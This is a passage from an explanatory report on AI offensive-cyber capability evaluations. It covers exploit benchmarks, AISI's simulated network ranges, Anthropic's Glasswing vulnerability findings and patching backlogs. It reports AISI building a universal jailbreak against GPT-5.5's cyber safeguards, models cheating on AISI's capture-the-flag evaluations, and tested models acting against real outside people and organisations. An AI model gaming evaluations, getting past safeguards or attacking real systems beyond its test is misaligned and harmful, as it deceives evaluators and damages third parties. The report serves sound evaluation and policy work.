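All of that evidence comes from tests Anthropic designed. In May, academic researchers published two harder tests of exploit writing, and their results give a better idea of how Mythos Preview compares with competing models.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on 898 real vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a hidden string. A second AI agent reads the transcript to check that the exploit used the given flaw.

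In the main runs, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of code in memory. They then repeated the successful cases with the defences on.

| Model | Given flaw exploited, defences off | Any flaw exploited, defences off | Given flaw exploited, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
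| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |

Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. Its lead over GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public that spring, looks smaller, although it grows once the defences are on. GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, with 22 exploits to 12, and Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as an especially important sign of advanced ability. The second column also shows that in 90 cases GPT-5.5 got in through a different flaw from the one it had been given, and Mythos Preview did so in 69.

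Two-hour runs probably understate what Mythos Preview can do. In runs of up to six hours, it kept producing new exploits without levelling off, whereas Opus 4.6 plateaued at about 15 within the first half-hour. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, though, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used a narrower and better-defended target. It tested models on 41 known V8 bugs with every deployed V8 defence switched on. Models got 300 turns and the patch for each bug, as an attacker would after a fix comes out. Software scored how far each model got through 16 steps, from running the faulty line of code, through crashing the program and reading its memory, to running code of its choice. This scoring shows where a model gets stuck, which a pass-or-fail test can't.

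Public models could nearly always reach the faulty code and often crashed the program, but they stalled at V8's internal sandbox. Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 of the 41 bugs. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 got there, on one bug, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's total rose to 21 with extra prompting in some runs. They also quote Lee, who had privately discussed the plan behind one of these exploits with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same bug. The two had dismissed the plan as too complex, but Lee said Mythos Preview carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly".

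### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI included both tests in its index of about fifteen benchmarks and fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. On that trend, a model as strong as Mythos Preview would have arrived about seven months later than it did, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

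These intervals overlap, so the index alone leaves some doubt about the size of the gap between the two. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and a test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Anthropic helped create the smart-contract test and ran its own models on the two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although Lee and Brumley verified the transcripts for their benchmark. AISI provided the independent check, and it also judged the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast.

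Epoch AI also found that people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 partly because their evidence came from different versions of it. Some evaluations had used an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Several of the older tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference.

The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's public launch is weak evidence about what would follow the release of a model without filters like OpenAI's. Sceptics often cite the launch because GPT-5.5 did similar things, but customers did not get the version that scored 120. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the safeguards off, under a programme for approved researchers. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked the model before its first action in 88% of cases, and in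 the rest it got no further than looking around. They used a standard prompt, so the result shows little about how well the filters would stop a determined user with a jailbreak.

### One flaw in curl

The best-known sceptic is Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most servers. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but, after weeks of waiting, instead received a report from someone who had run the model on curl's 176,000 lines of code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), his team found that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts the bug as a fourth false positive.) The report also described about twenty other bugs, with almost no false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype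 around the model was "primarily marketing", and he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools.

Curl is about the hardest project in which to show an improvement, because other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Epoch AI inferred from the scan that earlier models seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

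Later events make that inference doubtful. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by November 2026 the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year from all sources. Even if some of them entered the code after May, many were clearly already there, and the Mythos Preview scan missed most of those. One reason may be that the scan, as the report describes it, worked by reading the source code, whereas in Anthropic's own searches the model could run the program and test its guesses. A single scan is also a small effort compared with the thousand runs on OpenBSD.

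The curl result is therefore better evidence about that scan than about the model's limits. It is still evidence against the idea that anyone can find many serious flaws by running Mythos Preview on a project. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

### What AISLE's small models recognised

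The second objection comes from AISLE, the company behind the OpenSSL findings, which sells a competing system and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the FreeBSD overflow, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists Bruce Schneier and Gary Marcus among the sceptics who quoted the result.

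Fort gave the models in this test only the faulty function, explained what it did and mentioned that part of its input came from the network, whereas Mythos Preview had started with an entire operating system and had to find the function itself. Fort acknowledges this difference and argues that a well-designed system around a small model can narrow down which code to examine.

Finding the faulty code in a large codebase is difficult because of false alarms. Suppose a model checks 10,000 functions, one of which is faulty. If it recognises the faulty one but also flags half of the sound ones, it will produce about 5,000 false alarms. A model that also recognises the faulty function but flags only 1% of the sound ones will produce about 100. Both models would get full marks on a test that showed them only the faulty function.

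After a reader raised this point, Fort repeated the test with the repaired FreeBSD code, running six models three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a vulnerability, and only one model was right every time. Several of the successes in the original test may therefore reflect a tendency to call any suspicious-looking code vulnerable.

AISLE's later *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that searches a whole codebase without being told where to look. It reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with models as small as the cheapest one in the first test. AISLE also says it has matched Mythos Preview's number of catalogued FreeBSD discoveries. These results make a much better argument than the original test because they remove the main difference between AISLE's task and Mythos Preview's. The new flaws are stronger evidence than the known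 one, since it is easier to conclude that a scanner works when you already know the flaw is there.

Fort's small models could discuss how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but he did not ask them to build one and run it. He accepts that Mythos Preview has a real advantage in the inventive part of exploit writing, though he expects that giving the small models tools would narrow the gap.

### The jump in serious vulnerabilities

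Organisations using Mythos Preview found far more flaws, as would be expected if the model were much better at discovering them. Epoch AI counted the vulnerabilities rated High or Critical at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. The final figures will probably be higher, because flaws take time to reach the public catalogue.

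But these organisations were also looking much harder. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and OpenAI was funding a programme of its own. The number of flaws found is roughly the amount of searching multiplied by the yield of each search. If the 21 organisations tripled their searching, a 3.6-fold rise means the yield went up by only about a fifth. If they searched no more than before, all of the rise came from better tools. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to work out how much each factor contributed.

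Curl's experience suggests that part of the rise would have happened anyway. Stenberg says the flood of good AI-assisted reports began in about March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model. By late May, reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Mosk's comparison with Chinese firms, described earlier, controls for some of these industry-wide trends but not for the free credits.

Tests with a fixed number of attempts are more informative on this point. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6 in the OSS-Fuzz runs. In a similar benchmark that Anthropic reported later, it triggered a crash 76.7% of the time, against 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These results suggest a real improvement in finding vulnerabilities, though a smaller one than in exploiting them. But comparing equal numbers of runs rather than equal spending favors the more expensive model,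 and Fort puts the price of Mythos Preview at several times that of Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Both follow from its skill at writing exploits, since a working attack shows that the flaw is real. This saves human reviewers a lot of time, which may matter more to a maintainer than a longer list of possible flaws.

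The evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploit development, but the leap in vulnerability discovery is uncertain. Exploit development matters more to the decision to withhold the model. Cheap models could already help defenders look for flaws in their own code, so withholding Mythos Preview from the public set those defenders back less than critics feared. Attackers, however, had no model on general sale that could reliably break through V8's defences.

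### Where models stand now

That advantage did not last long. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to become widely available within six to twelve months. Claude Mythos 5 followed in June and was modestly stronger on cyber tests. In the system card for its successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that both match or exceed Mythos 5, and that Mythos 5.1 is well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test. Since 6 October, security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks have been able to apply for Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards. AISI rates a competing Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as comparable to Mythos 5.

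## The UK's simulated network attacks: from The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Much of the independent evidence on Mythos Preview and its rivals comes from AISI, which has tested the hacking ability of new models since 2023. It uses short exercises that each test one skill, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI keeps building harder tests because models keep solving them. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs in November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

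### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a string of text, the flag, where a model can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. They might put it in a file that only a server's administrator can read. If the model returns the right string, it has got in, so a computer can mark the test by checking the string.

AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It built the advanced ones with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The advanced tasks include working out what a program does without its source code, exploiting memory flaws, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware.

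AISI gives recent models five attempts at each task and averages the results. Each attempt can use up to 2.5 million tokens at the two easier levels and 50 million at the two harder ones. Leading models have solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level, so only the expert tasks are still hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

AISI's two expert scores for Mythos Preview differ, and it is unclear why. It reported 73% in April but 68.6% a few weeks later, when it tested GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also lists GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%.

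The most likely explanation for the difference between the two Mythos Preview scores is chance. The four later scores all fit a whole number of successes out of 105, the total for 21 tasks with five attempts each: 75 for GPT-5.5, 72 for Mythos Preview, 55 for GPT-5.4 and 51 for Opus 4.7. If the earlier 73% was also out of 105, it would be 77 successes, only five more than the later score. A gap that small could easily occur if AISI ran the same test twice. AISI may also have changed some tasks or tested a different version of the model.

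With 105 attempts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and wider if a model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. So the scores don't show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was better, but both were probably well ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

A correct flag also doesn't show how the model got it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers have to read the record of a run as well as its score to know whether the model used the skill they meant to measure.

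### Time horizons

Once models solve nearly every task, their scores can't rise much further. AISI therefore also tracks models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete reliably, which usually means 80% of the time. To measure length, it timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when allowed 2.5 million tokens per task.

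To measure progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

AISI revised the doubling time, *d*, from 8 months to 4.7. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the old rate and about 94 minutes at the new one.

The faster estimate, which covers the period since late 2024, doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on software engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

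But AISI's tasks soon became too easy to measure the horizon of the best models. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. If a model hardly ever fails, AISI can't tell at what task length its success rate would drop to 80%.

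AISI can calculate horizons for these models only because it limits them to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. This limit works for comparing models but, like any small budget, it understates what they can do.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. Mythos Preview never failed the tasks that take experts a full working day, yet it failed around three in ten attempts at expert-level tasks, even though it had 20 times as many tokens for them. The two results may come from different sets of tasks, but AISI also notes that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

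### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A real attacker has to combine many skills, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company with about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and use them to move from machine to machine until it can copy data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

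The testers give models credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how the 32 steps form nine milestones. The agent has the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and can use up to 100 million tokens. Long runs produce more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold condenses the earlier text.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, though AISI reported 3 of 10 in a May post. By then Anthropic had given AISI a later version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

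Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A result of 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 60%, and a result of 6 out of 10 is consistent with about 31% to 83%. The newer checkpoint's higher score on The Last Ones could therefore be due to chance.

The new checkpoint's results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of an improvement. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in a factory or power station. No model had completed it before, and the new checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview had both got stuck in the office part of the network, so their failures showed little about whether they could attack industrial equipment.

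The difference between checkpoints is a problem for any government that tests a model before release, because a result applies to the version tested and the developer may keep improving the model afterwards. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the best models can do.

AISI also concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the ranges had no defensive software, no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

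The lack of a penalty makes the success rates hard to apply to real attacks. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>). Failed attempts on a range only use up tokens, but a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders, who can then close the accounts or disconnect the machines that the next attempt would need.

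### Zero Energy

AISI's earlier ranges each had a weak path that the designers had planted for a model to find. AISI used Zero Energy to test whether a model could find its own way into a network with no planted path. It published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with the US security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped review its security design.

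The company's Windows computers rely on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The company has three separate directories, called forests, for its corporate side, network management and research. An intruder who takes over one forest doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. The computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and endpoint protection software automatically watches each machine for malicious activity.

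The model started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but had no account on the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research computers by recovering the hash of the main administrator's password. A password hash is a code that Windows computes from the password and often accepts in its place. The testers told the model its goal and nothing else.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

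According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired tools when existing ones failed. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and of how Windows and its network protocols work internally. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

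The jump from no successes to success in every run probably exaggerates how suddenly the models improved. If an attack has 20 essential steps, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its runs, while a model that gets each one right 99% of the time will complete about 82%. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore look like a new ability when testers score only the final goal.

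Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes tests on real software and hardware, found a large but less dramatic difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so these levels don't match how difficult the challenges are for models.

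### How realistic is Zero Energy?

Zero Energy is more realistic than the earlier ranges in some respects, but no range so far has included defenders who actively respond to the model's attacks.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Small company | Industrial control system | Research company with strong security |
| Route to the goal | Designers planted one | Designers planted one | None planted |
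| Defensive software | None | None | Automated endpoint protection |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None | None |
| Effect of setting off an alarm | None | None | Software may block an action, but nobody investigates |

In April AISI said it planned to add endpoint detection, active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges. Zero Energy has endpoint software but no security team. The median run of 15.4 hours would give a team many hours to notice the attack, but it would take a test to show whether the models could avoid being noticed or recover after losing access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders.

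Some conditions in Zero Energy made the attack easier. AISI switched off several Windows protections that worked badly inside its simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps password hashes and similar secrets in a protected part of memory. This matters because the goal of the test is a password hash, although Credential Guard would not have blocked every way of getting one. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

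A mistake in the network's router also helped the models. It let them send traffic that appeared to come from inside the company, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The test therefore doesn't show that they could have got through the company's outer defences. They still had to defeat the inner defences, which were the main point of the exercise.

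The router mistake weakens the claim that the models beat a fully hardened network, but it also makes the range more realistic. AISI and SpecterOps spent five months designing the range, and the NCSC reviewed it, but they still left an opening. Most organisations have larger networks and less time to check them. They also have old machines that nobody has removed and employees whom an attacker can trick, and Zero Energy had neither. However, most organisations now manage their accounts through cloud services, while the simulated company ran everything on its own computers, so success on Zero Energy doesn't show how well a model would attack those services.

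### What a government can learn from a range

A government can use a range to show that a model is dangerous, but a failed run doesn't prove that the model is safe. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has the ability to do so under those conditions, and Zorz reports AISI's view that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results further. A model that fails may have been limited by its budget, its scaffold or an obstacle that has little to do with the skill being tested, as happened on Cooling Tower.

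Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy. AISI repeated the attack on one network design instead of sampling many, so the result doesn't show what share of hospitals, banks or ministries the same model could break into. To estimate that, a government would need to test the model on several networks with different equipment and weaknesses.

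Ranges are more useful for comparing one model with another. A decision on release should depend on the marginal risk, meaning the risk the new model adds. GPT-6 Astra could do something that GPT-5.6 Sol could not, and GPT-6.2 Astra did the same thing for about 40% of the cost and in a little over a third of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore looks like a modest change if the government takes GPT-6 Astra as the baseline, but a very large one if it takes GPT-5.6 Sol.

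But the comparison leaves out how much a model helps a human attacker, which AISI did not measure on Zero Energy. A model that works alone for 15 hours might help an unskilled criminal much more than an expert who might already have been able to do the same job.

AISI also switched off the safeguards for all these runs, so the results show what someone could do with the models if the safeguards failed, rather than what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. Testers have to attack the safeguards separately to judge how likely they are to fail, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including those that required an agent to take several steps.

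OpenAI updated its safeguards in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. GPT-5.5 was already on general release when The Decoder reported this. Before the update, a skilled attacker with a jailbreak like AISI's could have got much of the ability that AISI had measured with the safeguards off, but AISI could not say how much an attacker could still get afterwards.

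Testing a model without safeguards also gives governments early warning about open-weight models. If these stay four to seven months behind the closed frontier, one that can solve Zero Energy may appear in the first half of 2027. AISI estimated the lag from different tasks, so the date is rough, but defenders can use it to plan even if the developer's safeguards hold.

Governments that want to use such results before a release have little time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it about a week later. Four days is enough time to do many runs in parallel, but not to build a new range if the old one proves too easy. Constantin reports that the results supported OpenAI's own judgement that both Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. AISI's evidence became public only after the launch.

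The tests can also cause harm. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that models under test had acted against real people and organisations outside the institute.

In response to Zero Energy, the British government published advice to defenders. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh warned that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. The NCSC wants organisations to revisit their risk assessments now, before attackers can use models like these freely.

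## Finding flaws faster than they can be fixed

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, which is the main argument for giving defenders early access. But a flaw remains exploitable until someone has checked it, told the software's maker, written a patch and persuaded users to install it. The best public record of these steps comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos Preview with selected organisations and does its own search for flaws in open-source software.

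### Anthropic's count in May

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the programme began, Anthropic reported that it and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

Anthropic reported that the model had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of these as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws by applying the second rate to all 6,202, which gives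 about 3,870. This assumes that reviewers would confirm the same share of the unchecked reports.

These results are less favorable to the model than April's, when reviewers agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the larger sample, they downgraded almost a third of the real flaws to medium or low.

Some of the flaws were still very serious. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates. Mythos Preview built an exploit that let an attacker forge these certificates, so that a fake banking site would look genuine to a device running wolfSSL. The library's developers have released a patch, but device makers still have to add it to their products and send out an update.

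### From candidate to patch

Anthropic tracks what happens to the open-source findings on a public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, covering all severities and all of its models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
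| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Not counted |

Humans had checked only one in six candidate flaws, and most of the confirmed flaws had not gone to maintainers as reviewed reports. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report every flaw it has confirmed, and some of the confirmed flaws turn out to be already known.

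The largest drop-off is between reporting a flaw and patching it. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws, or 12%. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy gives maintainers. That explanation no longer applies to the 1,596 reports it had sent by 22 May, according to a dashboard notice quoted by Openwall. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that first batch, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later, apart from any that Anthropic has since withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

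The backlog of unpatched reports also almost tripled between 22 May and 2 November, from 1,499 to 4,458, because the total number of reports rose by about 149 a week and the number of patches by only about 23. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some will never need a patch, though, because most reports don't go through the outside review and may be false alarms.

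### VulnCheck's criticism

The security firm VulnCheck has repeatedly checked Anthropic's claims against its disclosure ledger, which lists each finding on its own line. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) covers VulnCheck's November review, which counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The total of 5,083 almost exactly matches the number of reports on Anthropic's dashboard, but the ledger shows only about a third as many fixes as the dashboard does.

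*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports the same gap in August, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421. This may be because Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, which can be weeks after the patch, and may still mark the finding as only reported until then. By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small minority of the flaws.

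Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also calculated that only 0.8% of Anthropic's findings had led to a fix. That figure makes the programme look worse than it is, because he divided by all 26,153 candidates, most of which no human had examined. His comparison of severity ratings is a stronger criticism. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If maintainers trust the model's ratings, they will work on moderate flaws when they should be fixing dangerous ones.

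Anthropic was by then reporting that 91.4% of the reviewed findings were real. He doubted this too, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a duplicate can still be a real flaw, and Anthropic's rate includes flaws that someone had already reported. It also includes flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the code. The rate therefore measures how often the model is right about the code, and is a poor guide to how many of its reports are useful to a maintainer.

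Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that three of its totals fell in November because the company found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them.

### Why maintainers can't keep up

A maintainer who receives a report has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could reach it, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else, and publish a new version. Volunteers do this work for much open-source software. They were already receiving a large number of low-quality AI-written reports when Glasswing began. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, not counting those that were still unpatched.

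Companies that search their own code fix flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also sells a tool, Claude Security, that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of Anthropic's findings by about the same date. Those customers employ people to repair the code and don't have to negotiate with an outside finder, so finding flaws in bulk helps most when the finder can also fix them.

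Large software makers are also fixing more flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. By mid-November, the year's total of new CVEs had passed 100,000, over twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

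Little of that increase comes directly from Anthropic's open-source searches, which had produced 230 CVE records by early November. Most of these flaws existed before anyone catalogued them, so a higher total doesn't mean that software has become more dangerous, but it does create more work for the people who run it. Although Microsoft bundles its fixes so that nobody has to install 1,400 separate patches, a hospital still has to test whether such a large bundle will disrupt its equipment.

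### When a patch helps the attacker

An unfixed flaw is roughly as dangerous after it is reported as it was before its discovery, provided that the report stays secret and nobody else finds the flaw, but neither condition is certain to hold. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Someone else had probably found the flaw first in at least some of these cases, and an attacker could do the same. The growing store of reports on unfixed flaws is also an attractive target for spies.

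Once the maintainer publishes a fix, attackers can use it to find the flaw. If the new version has one extra line, which rejects usernames longer than 16 characters, an attacker needs only to work out what to put after the sixteenth character. Such clues are especially easy to find in open-source projects because they often publish the changed code before most users have a new version to install.

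Each patch starts a race between users installing it and attackers writing an exploit for the flaw it fixes. Models that write exploits as quickly as Mythos Preview did for known Linux flaws make attackers much faster, and mass discovery of flaws starts thousands of these races. Owners who install updates automatically will usually win. For the rest, the discovery can mean longer exposure than if nobody had found the flaw.

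AI can speed up some of the repair work. A model can write a patch, check that the original exploit no longer works and run the project's tests before a maintainer sees the report. It could also remove duplicate reports and judge severity, although the ledger suggests that Claude needs to improve at both. Someone still has to check the patches, since some of the AI-written repairs that Heldt and colleagues tested were incomplete. A patch also doesn't protect a machine whose owner can't take it offline to install the update. Anthropic's advice to organisations includes measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

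### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government has tried to organise the flow of reports. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning to avoid duplicate work, confirm which flaws are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches.

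The clearinghouse is responsible for getting machine-found flaws to defenders, but the order does not specify how. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) complained that the order does not address how these flaws will reach defenders at all, which is a little unfair given the clearinghouse's role.

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It brings together the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department with infrastructure operators and open-source organisations. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws. At launch the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day. It also had not said how it would protect the data, which is a serious omission because a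 central list of unpatched flaws would be more valuable to a spy than any one company's list.

Most public information about Gold Eagle describes its design rather than its results. The experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had promised too much but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful when 100,000 CVEs arrive in a year. A shared list could also keep duplicates from reaching maintainers, though it would not increase the number of maintainers.

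### Weaknesses in the mathematics

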